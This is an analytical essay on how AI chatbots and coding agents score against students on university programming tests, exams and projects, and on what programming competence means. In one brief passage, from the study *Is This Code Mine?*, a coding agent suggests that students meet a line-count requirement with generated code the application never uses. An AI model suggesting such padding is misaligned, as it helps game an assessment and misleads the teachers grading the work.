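Four of the chatbots easily reached the pass mark of 12 on all three versions of test 1. Copilot got full marks on two versions and zero on the third because of its mistake with quotation marks. The zero pulled its average below the pass mark. Claude's missing import lowered its average on test 2 by just as much. Every other program on either test scored at least 15.

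Most of the other marks were lost for missing details in the instructions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek never specified the required file encoding (the system a computer uses to store text as numbers), so each lost a quarter of a mark on every version of test 1. On test 2, ChatGPT repeatedly made methods public when the instructions implied that they should be private, as its predecessor had done the year before. Gemini was the only chatbot to get full marks on all six programs.

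All five chatbots scored above the student average on the exam. Lepp and Kaimre place DeepSeek and Copilot within the upper quartile and the other three above it. ChatGPT scored highest of the five, about 1.1 standard deviations above the student mean. None of them reached the top tenth of the class.

ChatGPT's exam score rose by 7.2 marks in a year, from below the lower quartile to above the upper quartile. One question in each exam includes pictures of a program's graphical output, which the researchers couldn't enter into either chatbot in 2025, so each chatbot lost 2 marks. In 2026 ChatGPT could attempt these questions and averaged 1.4 marks on them. The other 5.8 marks of the gain came from better answers elsewhere, including on class hierarchies and stacks, which it had trouble with in 2025.

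In the earlier study, *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?*, Lepp and Kaimre suggested that using Estonian might explain why ChatGPT had ranked lower than AI tools in some English-language courses. The newer chatbots did much better on the same Estonian questions, so the language can't have been much of an obstacle for them.

### Beating the average without beating most students

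A student whose program doesn't compile gets zero at Tartu, just as the chatbots did. A few zeros can lower a class's mean a lot while hardly changing its median, the middle score when all the scores are put in order. Suppose that 265 of 285 students average 15.7 marks and the other 20 get zero. The class mean is then 14.6, which is 1.1 marks below the average of the 265.

The 285 students who took the real test 1 had a mean score of 14.61 and a median of 15.7. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 14.65 in 2025, which is above the student mean but more than a mark below the median. On two of the three versions it scored below the lower quartile, so at least three quarters of the students did better.

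The mean and median were closer together on the exam, but Copilot's 2025 score fell between them. It scored 27.13, above the mean of 26.90 but below the median of 27.33, so at least half of the students did better. Copilot lost 2 marks on the graphics question, which the researchers couldn't enter. Even a quarter of a mark there would have put it above the median.

The chatbots' lead on test 1 in 2026 looks less impressive for the same reason. Full marks are 1.39 above the student mean but only 0.3 above the median. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were ahead of the median by 0.05 marks, and on one version they only equalled it. Half of the students scored 15.7 or more, so this test can barely show that a chatbot is better than a good student. The exam is more informative, because the median student lost nearly 6 of the 33 marks.

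### One attempt per task

Each chatbot wrote only six programs for the Tartu tests, one for each version. Of the 30 programs, 28 earned at least 15 marks and two earned zero. That is too few programs to show whether Copilot and Claude are more likely than the others to produce code that doesn't compile. If every program had a 1 in 15 chance of earning zero, a chatbot that wrote three programs would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one zero. Copilot's last place on test 1 and Claude's on test 2 could easily be bad luck.

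With the quotation marks corrected, Copilot would average 15.67 on test 1, above the student mean and just below the median, and Claude would have full marks on both tests. To reduce the role of luck, Geng and colleagues asked ChatGPT every OCaml homework question five times and averaged the scores.

Averaging creates a different problem in the Tartu exam, because each chatbot's score is an average over many questions, while each student's score comes from a single exam. A student could get into the top tenth with a lucky set of questions, but a chatbot had to perform at that level on average. ChatGPT averaged 31, but it would probably have scored in the top tenth on some sets of questions and well outside it on others.

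The students and chatbots also worked under different conditions. In the programming tests, the chatbots were at a disadvantage because they couldn't try out and correct their programs as students could. In the exam, students had only an hour and couldn't return to earlier questions. A chatbot can answer such questions in seconds, so a time limit that lowers students' marks makes little difference to it.

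No one can calculate the net effect of these differences. If students had been given unlimited time in the exam, they would probably have scored higher, and the chatbots would have ranked lower with the same answers. The chatbots would probably have avoided both zeros if they had been able to compile their programs.

The comparison also covers only the tests and exam, which carry about 64% of the final grade. The rest includes group projects, which Lepp and Kaimre left out, so a chatbot's rank in the exam may differ from the rank it would have in the whole course.

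### Equal totals, opposite strengths

Suppose an exam has 50 marks for writing programs and 50 for questions about concepts. Ana and Ben both get 70, and Chris is an average student.

| | Writing programs | Concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Ben | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Chris | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Ana and Ben are tied, ten marks ahead of Chris. But Ana knows less than Chris about concepts, and Ben is worse than Chris at writing programs. If the course required at least 30 marks in each part, Chris would pass but Ana and Ben would fail.

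Whether Ana or Ben scores higher also depends on the weights. If programs counted for 70% of the grade and concepts for 30%, Ana would have 78% and Ben 62%. Reversing the weights would swap their scores. Their equal totals on the original exam therefore don't justify expecting them to do equally well on another one.

ChatGPT's results in the OCaml course resemble Ana's. Without help, it got 63.5 of 75 marks (85%) for completing code on the final exam, but only 15.5 of 45 (34%) on the conceptual questions. It did well on some topics that Geng and colleagues describe as hard for students, such as lazy programming, in which a program delays a calculation until it needs the result. It had much more trouble working out the types of expressions, for example whether a piece of code produces a number or a function.

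*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, a newer study of the same course, found a smaller difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the highest level on 69.8% of the homework problems and solved 58.4% of the conceptual questions. These figures come from different marking tasks, so the gap between them is only approximate.

At Tartu, the chatbots' clearest weaknesses were in questions about interfaces and abstract classes. An interface in Java usually lists methods that a class must provide, without their code. An abstract class is an incomplete class that other classes can build on. In the exam, Gemini and Claude both wrongly answered that a class must implement an interface if the two share a method name. A class implements an interface only if the programmer declares that it does.

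Gemini and Claude got full marks on test 1, where one task was to write an abstract class that implements an interface. They could use these features correctly in a program whose specification ran to over a hundred words and still get a short question about the rules wrong. A student who wrote the same program might well make the same mistake, since Lepp and Kaimre note that several of the chatbots' errors resemble known beginner misconceptions.

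Despite this weakness, the models earned most of the marks across the four sets of questions on interfaces and abstract classes: 83% for Copilot, 91% for Claude and 97% for Gemini. Gemini did worse on the graphics questions, where its average of 0.8 out of 2 accounts for more than half of the marks it lost in the whole exam.

Lepp and Kaimre observe that the chatbots other than ChatGPT generally did better on whole programs than on short conceptual questions. The students did too, with a median of 98% on test 1, 92% on test 2 and 83% in the exam. That drop is larger than any chatbot's if we exclude the two programs that didn't compile. The exam may have been harder for everyone. To find out whether a chatbot has different strengths from students, we need to compare their marks on the same questions.

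Bordt and von Luxburg compared GPT-3.5 with students on each of the ten exercises in their exam. GPT-3.5 gave a very good answer on dynamic programming (solving a large problem by combining the solutions to smaller ones), which students tended to find difficult. It did badly on exercises that asked for the steps of standard algorithms, often as a drawing of a graph, although these were among the easiest for students. Most of this difference isn't visible in GPT-3.5's total, which was only 3.4 marks below the student average.

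Yan and colleagues found much more agreement between models and students. In their experiment, ten models and 120 students took the same exam of eight programming problems. Problems that fewer students solved were generally solved by fewer models too, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two difficulty rankings matched perfectly. This is evidence against the idea that completely different problems are hard for models and students.

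However, all eight problems required a program, so the experiment couldn't reveal a gap between writing code and answering questions about concepts. Combining ten models can also hide differences between them. The agreement may be weaker for beginners' work. When Yan and colleagues asked a model to rate the difficulty of problems without solving them, the absolute correlation between its ratings and student success was 0.87 on 79 problems from 11 parallel classes, but only 0.55 on 106 problems from an introductory course. Even a perfect match in the order of difficulty wouldn't establish measurement invariance, which requires that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of item scores regardless of group.

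## What project work adds, and what happens when it is left out

Comparisons between models and students have so far relied almost entirely on quizzes, tests and exams, most of which students finish in an hour or two. Many programming courses also set projects that take days or months. *Teaching Introduction to Programming in the Times of AI* (Avouris, Sgarbas and colleagues, 2025) describes a first Python course at the Hellenic Open University in Greece, where groups of four or five students spend 20 weeks on one project that counts for 70% of the grade. Each group hands in a program and a ten-page report, and each student adds two pages about their own contribution.

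### What a project asks for

A test item usually specifies the design. A student who has to write `average_positive(values)` already knows the function's name, its input and what it should return. Suppose instead that the project is to write a program that tracks a small library's loans. The student has to decide what information to store, how to divide the program into classes and files, and what should happen when somebody asks for a book that is already out. If the student stores only the current borrower's name with each book, the program will work until the librarian wants a list of past loans. The student then has to change working code and may break something else.

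Much of the effort in a project goes into running the program, finding faults and fixing them. In PPP, the project-based Python course that Savelka and colleagues used, a project takes several days of sustained work, and one of the eight projects is entirely about debugging, restructuring, testing and packaging code.

Projects differ in how many design decisions they leave to students. PPP's instructions divide each project into tasks, and the autograder checks precise requirements. At Tartu, groups have some freedom over what they build, so they make more of these decisions.

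That freedom makes marking harder. In *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop for computing teachers. One of the teachers had set an open-ended final project in a systems programming course with 700 students, and she graded a written explanation and a short video instead of the code. Marking still took an enormous amount of time, and when she eventually looked at the code, she found it was poor and clearly didn't meet the specification.

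### What a pass without projects can mean

Researchers have good reason to leave out projects if they want to mark a model's work fairly. Borges and colleagues excluded project and laboratory work at EPFL because it has no "correct answer" that a marker can easily check. Lepp and Kaimre left out Tartu's group projects because they were graded inconsistently. But if projects count towards the course grade, that grade can't be calculated without them, so a pass in these studies covers only part of the course.

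How much this matters depends on the weight of the missing part. If that weight is w and the model's score on everything else is s, the total for the whole course must lie in this range:

(1 − w)s ≤ total ≤ (1 − w)s + w

The lower limit assumes no marks for the missing work, and the upper limit assumes full marks. If the pass mark is below the lower limit, the model passes regardless of how it would have done on the projects, and if the pass mark is above the upper limit, the model fails. If the pass mark is between the two limits, the result depends on the missing project marks.

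At Tartu, the two tests and the exam make up about 64% of the grade. Lepp and Kaimre didn't calculate course totals, but by their figures the five chatbots earned 55% to 62% of all course marks from these three components alone. The pass mark is 51%, so every chatbot would pass on its average marks even with zero for projects, homework and attendance, as long as only the total counted. Leaving out the projects therefore does little to weaken the claim that the chatbots could earn credit for this course.

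In the Greek course, by contrast, assignments carry only 30% of the grade. Avouris and colleagues gave the course's four assignments to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 38.4 out of 40. That contributes 28.8 percentage points to the course grade, so the model's total could be anywhere from 28.8% to 98.8%, and we can't tell from the assignments alone whether it would pass.

Calculating these limits for EPFL requires knowing how much the projects count toward the grade in each course. In their abstract, Borges and colleagues accurately describe their results as passes on "non-project assessments". Reading them as passes on whole courses assumes that GPT-4 would have done about as well on the projects as on the questions.

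### ChatGPT's projects in a control systems course

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested a model on every component of a course, including its projects. The course, at the University of Illinois, teaches third-year aerospace students to design controllers, programs that steer a physical system towards a desired state. Its three projects require a lot of Python.

In autumn 2024, the researchers tested the free version of ChatGPT on about 115 pieces of coursework. They imitated a student who wants to do as little as possible, pasting in the questions and handing in the answers without improving them. They tried screenshots of the questions, then plain text, then text preceded by the relevant lecture notes. Including the notes worked best, and the results below come from that method.

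| | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

ChatGPT outscored the class by almost 5 points on the exams but trailed it by almost 17 on the projects. Its code generally performed the basic functions, but ChatGPT was weak at integrating the parts of a system, handling errors and making the program efficient. In the reports, it described methods and results fairly well but had trouble justifying its design choices, and it made up precise measurements. Giving it further attempts and lecture notes raised its project code score only from 56.2% to 58.5%.

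ChatGPT's reports scored 65.8%. The overall project score was 64.34%, which implies that the code counted for about 20% of the mark and the report for about 80%. Most of the "project" score therefore reflects technical writing. If the code had counted for 80% and the report for 20%, ChatGPT would have scored about 60% on the projects, on the border between a D and an F in this course.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't state the weights of the components, but a later syllabus by Melkior Ornik, one of the researchers, supports the earlier estimate of about 30% for projects. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *AE 353* (2026) gives 20% to homework, 30% to midterm exams, 30% to projects and 20% to the final exam. These weights reproduce both totals from 2024 to the second decimal place:

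ChatGPT: 0.2 × 90.38 + 0.5 × 89.72 + 0.3 × 64.34 = 82.24

Class: 0.2 × 91.44 + 0.5 × 84.81 + 0.3 × 80.99 = 84.99

The same formula gives the totals under other project weights, with homework and exams kept in their original ratio of two to five. The study doesn't include this calculation.

| Weight of projects | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.9% | 86.7% |
| 30%, as in the course | 82.2% | 85.0% |
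| 80%, as in PPP | 69.5% | 82.1% |

Without the projects, ChatGPT would have scored higher than the average student. It falls behind once projects count for more than about 16% of the grade. At 80%, it is almost 13 points behind and its grade drops from a B to a D+. These are rough estimates, because students would probably work harder on projects that counted for more.

However, ChatGPT would have passed whatever weight the projects had, because it scored above 60%, the syllabus's minimum for a D, on all three components. Leaving out the projects would have overstated its grade by more than 7 points. ChatGPT would have failed if the course had required at least 70% on projects, as PPP does for each unit.

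### Estimated marks in Brno

Some studies include programming assignments but don't mark them as a teacher would. Malinka, Perešíni and colleagues (2023), in *On the Educational Impact of ChatGPT*, tested an early version of ChatGPT on four computer security courses at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, using the original Czech questions. They calculated final results for three of the courses, all with a pass mark of 50%.

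| Course | Components and weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Multiple-choice test 60%, written exam 40% | Fail with copied test answers, pass with interpreted ones |
| C | Programming assignment 30%, written exam 70% | Pass |
| D | Essay 35%, written exam 65% | Pass |

In this study's course A, ChatGPT failed when the researchers copied its test answers directly. It passed when a person with basic knowledge of the subject read its explanations and adjusted the answers. Lepp and Kaimre therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as showing that ChatGPT passed all four courses.

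Only course C's result includes programming. Its assignment was an individual project of less than 1,000 lines in which students implement RSA, a well-known encryption method. Malinka and colleagues used ChatGPT as an assistant, which in their scheme means that the user understands its output, asks specific questions and corrects errors. They compared its code and advice with students' work and estimated a mark of 40% or more.

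The programming assignment had little influence on whether a student passed. A student who scored 40% on it would need about 54% in the written exam to reach 50% overall, and one who scored zero could still pass with 72% in the exam. Someone who can explain security well but can barely program could therefore pass the course.

Malinka and colleagues also tried a larger project, meant for teams of two or three students. They took it from an information systems course because the security courses had nothing like it. The task was to build a web application through which citizens report problems to their city. ChatGPT produced a database design that three lecturers judged to be as good as an average student's. It also organised its files better than most students did and wrote code for parts of the site, such as the login page. But the researchers didn't give the project a mark, so it doesn't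 count towards any of the passes.

### Who divided the project into tasks?

Even when a model's project work gets a mark, people may have done some of the planning. Savelka and colleagues couldn't give GPT-3.5 a whole PPP project because the model could handle only 4,097 tokens (roughly words) at a time, including its answer. The instructions for the fifth project alone came to about 22,500 tokens. GPT-4's limit of 8,192 was also too low, although a version with a higher limit existed.

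The course divided the eight projects into 32 tasks, and Savelka and colleagues submitted each task separately. If a task was still too long, they first reserved less space for the answer and then cut instructions they didn't expect to help the model. As a last resort, they split the task into smaller activities if its parts were only loosely connected.

In the library example, this would be like replacing "write a program that manages loans" with separate requests for a `Book` class, a function that records a loan and a function that lists overdue books. Whoever writes these requests has to know which parts the program needs and which can be written independently. The model then writes each part, which is the kind of work a test item requires.

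The researchers' claim of "no human involvement" is therefore true of only part of the process. Nobody corrected GPT-4's code or explained its mistakes, and it received the same automatic feedback that students receive. But people selected and shortened the instructions and decided where to split the tasks.

This is a minor problem for the credit claim. Most of the planning was in the course materials, so PPP's students didn't do it either. A student using GPT-4 could have pasted in the 32 tasks and probably found sensible places to split the longer ones, since the parts were only loosely connected. It matters more for the competence claim, because the marks are evidence that GPT-4 could implement parts somebody else had defined, but little evidence of whether it could have planned a project.

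By 2025 a model could do more of this itself. Avouris and colleagues gave o3-mini-high the complete three-page specification for one of the Greek course's projects, a card game for up to four players. The model wrote over 350 lines of code and chose to organise them into three classes. But a person had to run the game to discover that it didn't end when the cards ran out, didn't clearly show whose turn it was, and stopped after the first move when someone played against the computer. The researchers described these faults to the model and repeated the cycle several times. After about two hours they had a working game, without writing any Python or discussing the program's structure.

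Avouris and colleagues then asked the model for help with the students' individual reports. It suggested that one member could have written the game's logic, another the graphical interface, and that the other two could have handled testing and documentation. None of this teamwork had taken place. A group project is meant to show that students can share work and combine the results, but here a single user could have produced all four reports. Avouris and colleagues didn't grade the game or the reports, so we don't know what mark the work would have received.

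### Coding agents on whole projects

Coding agents have removed many of the obstacles that models faced in 2023. They can open the files they need, so nobody has to fit a project into one short prompt, and they can test their own code. In one PPP task, GPT-3.5 had to extract the area code from a phone number and took the wrong three characters. After the autograder showed it some of the incorrect results, the model moved the selection in the wrong direction. An agent could print the phone number and check which characters it was selecting.

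*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects from an online system that marks undergraduates' programs. The projects include interpreters (programs that run other programs) and data storage systems, and the reference solutions average about ten source files. Some projects come with partly finished code. In the others, the agent gets a written specification and has to plan the structure, create the files and get the program to run. The limit on submissions ranges from 2 to 18, depending on the project.

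The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5, scored 77.85 out of 100. Tests of the running program made up 80% of the score, and a language model's review of whether the code followed the rules made up the other 20%. Codex scored 79.8 on projects with starting code and 72.0 on those without. Codex did its own planning, so the score is better evidence about project work than GPT-4's marks in PPP.

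Lu and colleagues also report an acceptance rate of only 27.38% across all the agents. This is compatible with the agents' much higher scores, because a program that passes most of the tests earns most of the marks but is accepted only if it passes them all. An agent that succeeds on its fourth submission also adds three rejections to the total. In a course that gives marks for partial success, these agents would do much better than the acceptance rate suggests.

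Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents longer tasks in *LoopsBench*. Of the 112 tasks, 57 are university course projects for which students have at least two and a half months. The best result in the study came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which fully solved 25% of the 112 tasks with the Opus 4.7 model. That figure also covers tasks from open-source software and research code, so it isn't a score for the course projects alone. The agents often overlooked which parts of a project depended on others, and their later changes sometimes broke parts that had worked. They had some help with planning, because Li and colleagues gave them separate requirements for each part.

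Neither test used projects from a first programming course or a teacher's marking scheme for students. No published study appears to have had a coding agent complete all the projects of such a course and marked it by the same rules as the students. The evidence that an agent would pass those projects is therefore indirect, but fairly strong. The game that took o3-mini-high two hours was a complete first-course project of about 400 lines, and the person only played it and reported what went wrong. Agents can now do much of that testing themselves, and the projects in *ProjDevBench* are much harder than a card game. An agent's failure to finish a project meant to take two and a half months of advanced work is weak evidence that it would fail a beginner's project.

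Some teachers hope that projects will be harder for AI than exams. Borges and colleagues recommended larger projects because these require planning and problem-solving decisions, although their own data contained no projects. At the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe, one participant said that programming assignments that resist AI are no longer possible, and another thought such assignments might last a semester. The group discussing open-ended work concluded that AI still couldn't take over deciding what to build.

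But students already share the work of specifying a program with coding agents. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students, most of them close to graduation, who had a week to build an application with agents. The pairs chose their own topics and had to write specifications before asking for code. The agents wrote 69% of the specifications, sometimes from a prompt of a few words, and the students credited themselves with only about half of the ideas.

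The assignment also required at least 100,000 lines of code. Three pairs reached that target, all by including generated code that their application never used. The agent had suggested doing this to one of the pairs.

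## What competence in programming means

Whether a pass shows that a model can program depends on what "can program" means. It could mean getting good results, having a capacity that explains those results, having several separate skills, or understanding why a program is built the way it is. These definitions usually lead to the same answer for a good student at the end of a course, but to different answers for some machines and for a student who has memorised past papers.

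### Reliable success across a range of tasks

By the simplest definition, people or systems are competent if they reliably succeed across a stated range of tasks and conditions, including tasks they haven't been tested on. The range matters because "can write Python" could mean anything from `average_positive` to a web application. The conditions matter too, because Tartu's students could run their code in the programming tests but not in the exam, and some may be reliable only when they can run it.

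McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues (2001), in *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, write that computer science programmes aim to produce students who can "reliably follow" five steps. The steps are to pick out what matters in a problem description, divide the problem into parts, solve the parts, combine them into a working program, and test and revise the result.

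Any test covers only a sample of programming tasks. Suppose a student can solve 90% of all such tasks. The student has about a 35% chance of making no mistakes on ten tasks picked at random, and about a 4% chance on 30. So a student with a perfect score on a short test may still fail one task in ten overall. Teachers also have to choose tasks that students can finish in the time available and that somebody can mark, so a score is weaker evidence about tasks that are longer or harder to grade.

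### A capacity that performance can hide or imitate

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a speaker knows about a language) from performance (what the speaker says). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday". People who know the grammar also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses, because they run out of working memory.

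Psychologists separate competence from performance by removing a constraint and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. When researchers show them objects that float without support, they stare for longer, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. An experiment with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky had the opposite result. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach Nim sign language, but he still didn't learn its grammar. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care.

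In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. They criticize researchers for readily using this distinction to discount a model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures.

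In one study, people beat language models at handling nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model may also fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps, much as a student might need pen and paper for a calculation.

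This definition is risky because someone who wants to defend a model can excuse any failure as a slip. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns about the opposite inconsistency, overlooking people's mistakes while expecting near-perfect scores from models. The fair approach is to treat people and models alike, and then check whether a failure was a slip. Copilot's misplaced quotation marks at Tartu look like a slip, since it got full marks on the other two versions of the test. Letting it compile the program and try again would have been better evidence, because a system that still couldn't fix the error would be missing something more important.

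### Tracing, explaining and writing code

Researchers in computing education usually study programming as a set of skills that they can test separately. Two large studies of students found surprising weaknesses in these skills.

McCracken and colleagues tested 217 students in first-year computing courses at four universities. The students had 60 or 90 minutes to write a calculator program in Java or C++. One version of the exercise used postfix notation, in which the operator comes after the numbers, so that `3 4 + 2 *` means (3 + 4) × 2. The usual solution uses a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the top item first. The program puts 3 and 4 on the stack, replaces them with 7 when it reaches the plus sign, puts 2 on top, and replaces 7 and 2 with 14 when it reaches the multiplication sign. The other two versions used ordinary notation, one with parentheses and one without.

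The researchers had expected a student at the end of the first year to solve the hardest version in about an hour and a half. The average score was 22.9 out of 110. Students earned 46% of the marks for style, 24% of the marks for running without errors, and less than 3% of the marks for handling the test inputs correctly. Many programs didn't compile. The scores clustered in two groups, a large one near the bottom and a smaller one noticeably higher.

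McCracken and colleagues conclude that the students had got through their courses on "knowledge, rather than their skills". The low scores are good evidence that many of these students couldn't write such a program under those conditions, but weaker evidence about what passing a course shows, because the researchers don't report the students' course grades. They also admit misjudging the exercises. They had rated the postfix calculator as the easiest, but it was hard for anyone who hadn't studied stacks. Three universities used volunteers, and each instructor applied the marking criteria separately.

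The low scores may have meant that students knew the language but couldn't solve problems. *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (Lister, Adams et al., 2004) tested another explanation, that many students couldn't reliably read code. The study used 12 multiple-choice questions about loops and arrays (numbered lists of values). Of the 941 students who took part, across seven countries, 556 answered all 12.

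In some questions, students had to work out the result of a piece of code. In one, a loop works backwards through the arrays 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7 and counts the numbers they share. The count is 2, rather than the tempting answer of 3, because the loop stops before it compares the first positions. About 65% of students got this right. In other questions, students had to identify the missing line of a program, and these were generally harder.

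Students averaged about 60% across the 12 questions, and 23% of them got no more than four right. One institution supplied over half of these students, and without it the share scoring four or less rises to 29%. These results are much better than McCracken's, as one would expect if reading short pieces of code is easier than writing a whole program. Lister and colleagues think the middle half of the students had "fragile" knowledge, meaning that they understood loops and arrays but couldn't reliably follow a long chain of steps.

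The researchers also examined the scratch paper of 56 students. When students kept a table of the variables' changing values, they got 77% of the questions right, compared with 50% when they wrote nothing. Stronger students may be more likely to keep a table, but if the table itself helps, some of the wrong answers came from limited memory rather than ignorance of the language.

Lister and colleagues assumed that students must be able to read code before they can solve programming problems, and they recommended testing the same students on both. Venables, Tan and Lister, in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, also considered a third skill, explaining what code does. For `average_positive`, tracing means working out that `[3, -1, 5]` gives 4.0, while explaining means saying that the function averages the positive numbers and returns 0 if there are none. Students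 can be better at one of these skills than another, and some have difficulty explaining their own working programs.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that programmers mainly build a theory of how a program handles some part of the world, and that even a perfect program text leaves this theory out. Naur takes this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

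A programmer with the theory of a program knows more than its text and documentation contain. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and find a good way to change the program by seeing how a new demand resembles what it already does. In the library example, the programmer might explain that each book stores only its current borrower because the librarian never needed past loans. If the librarian now wants to see past loans, the programmer can see that a loan should become a record of its own.

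Naur's main evidence comes from work on a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full program text, extensive notes on the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, it proposed several major additions that would have worked but would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The first group saw the problems instantly and suggested solutions that fit the existing structure. Later programmers worked on the compiler without this advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

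Naur says a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people keep using it. A new team can't recover the same theory from the documents alone, so Naur would often prefer that the new team start again.

The compiler shows convincingly how much a design document can leave out, but Naur relies on a few cases from experience, all involving large programs. A 20-line exercise is different, because one person can understand it completely from its text. Naur also argues that nobody can reduce the necessary judgements of similarity to rules, just as nobody can state criteria for recognising a face, and concludes that the theory belongs only to human beings. But machines now learn to recognise faces from examples, without being given a list of criteria. The lack of written rules therefore no longer shows that a language model can't have a theory of a program, though this doesn't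 prove that it has one.

### Three difficult cases

The first case is a student who has memorised past papers and their solutions but can't solve anything that differs much from them.

The second is a version of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a table that people prepared in advance. In this version, the table holds a good answer to every programming question up to some maximum length, including follow-up questions. Nobody could build it, because there are more than 10³⁹⁵ possible strings of 200 keyboard characters and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But the machine is useful for testing definitions because it gives the right answers without working anything out.

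The third is a programmer who writes good code at work but fails a written quiz.

| Definition of competence | Memorising student | Block's machine | Programmer who fails the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable success | No | Yes, up to its length limit | Yes, for writing programs |
| Underlying capacity | No | No | Probably |
| Component skills | No | Yes, if test results are enough | Only in part |
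| Theory of a program | No | No | Yes, if they can explain and adapt their programs |

A student who has only memorised answers could pass an exam that repeats old questions, but isn't competent on any of the definitions. The student's success isn't reliable, because it doesn't extend to new tasks, and the student lacks the capacity that the exam result suggests. A test of tracing or writing code with new questions would reveal this, and so would asking the student to adapt a memorised program.

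It can be hard to tell memorising from learning. Students at the institution that wrote Lister's questions had practised on a slightly different version of the last one. They scored 67% on it, compared with 38% in the main study. On the other 11 questions they led by only about 7 points on average. Practice probably explains much of the extra lead, but the students may have learned a method from it and not just an answer. The same person or system can also do both. Millière and Rathkopf describe neural networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still got new sums wrong because memorised answers interfered. It takes separate evidence to tell whether language models' exam results come from memory.

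Block's machine succeeds at every task within its range, so on the first definition it is competent. Millière and Rathkopf would disagree, since they say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition because it couldn't deal with new cases. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries but doesn't include 1,000 + 1. The same objection applies to Block's machine outside its range. A person who knows how to add can add longer numbers given more paper and time, but extra time doesn't help a lookup table produce answers it doesn't contain.

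Whether the machine is competent on the third definition depends on what counts as a skill. It would get full marks for tracing, explaining and writing, but it never follows a loop or plans a program. Naur's definition is also hard to apply, because the machine could produce a justification for any part of a program and good suggestions for changing it. Naur would still say that it has no theory, since the table is only a text and the people who prepared it did all the thinking.

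The programmer who fails the quiz shows why the range of tasks has to be explicit. The programmer is competent if the range covers only writing programs with a computer, but may not be if it also includes tracing code on paper. In that case, we would need to find out why the programmer failed. Nerves or unfamiliar terms would be a poor reason to deny competence. But if, in a relaxed conversation, the programmer still couldn't predict what a simple loop does, the failure would reflect a real gap.

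Under the third definition, the programmer has one skill and may lack the other two. Naur judges programmers by whether they can explain and adapt the programs they are responsible for, so a quiz about unfamiliar snippets is almost irrelevant to him.

### Does competence require understanding?

People who think competence doesn't require understanding can use Ryle's own argument. As Naur explains it, people can tell jokes, speak grammatically or fish intelligently without being able to state what they are doing. If every intelligent action depended on first following a rule, people would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. So it must be possible to do something well without a theory of it. An employer who needs a working program also has little reason to reject one because its writer explains it poorly.

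Alan Turing's approach to machine intelligence also supports this side. Turing replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of how well they can imitate a person in conversation. Rapaport (2026) defends this approach in *Has AI Succeeded?*, arguing that whether we take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". We judge other people's understanding by what they say and do, so it seems unfair to demand more from a machine. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that a model can be competent at addition even if its method is quite unlike a person's, as long as the method is general.

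The best opposing argument is that nobody can test every task in advance, and understanding gives us a reason to expect success on the untested ones. The second compiler group's additions would have produced the right results, so tests of the program's output would have missed the damage to its structure until somebody needed to make further changes. A programmer who understood the design could have avoided the damage.

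Some philosophers go further and deny that correct answers are ever enough. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives good answers in Chinese by following instructions for manipulating symbols. Block's machine illustrates a similar point with even less processing.

Much of this disagreement disappears if "understanding" means being able to explain a program, predict what it will do and change it well. These are all tasks, so we can add them to the range in the first definition. Turing thought an oral exam could reveal whether someone "really understands something" or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport distinguishes a friendly conversation from aggressive probing by an expert. Only the probing is much use here, because someone who has learned by rote can answer a few easy questions.

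The two sides would still disagree about Block's machine, which would pass any oral exam within its limit, but nobody can build it. A real system has far too little storage for a complete table of answers, so if it keeps succeeding on varied questions that are new to it, it must be doing something more general than looking them up. When judging real students and models, it is therefore best to treat understanding as a reason to expect further success, and to test for it by asking them to explain and change programs. A definition of competence need not require more than these abilities.

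### Which kind of competence a course pass measures

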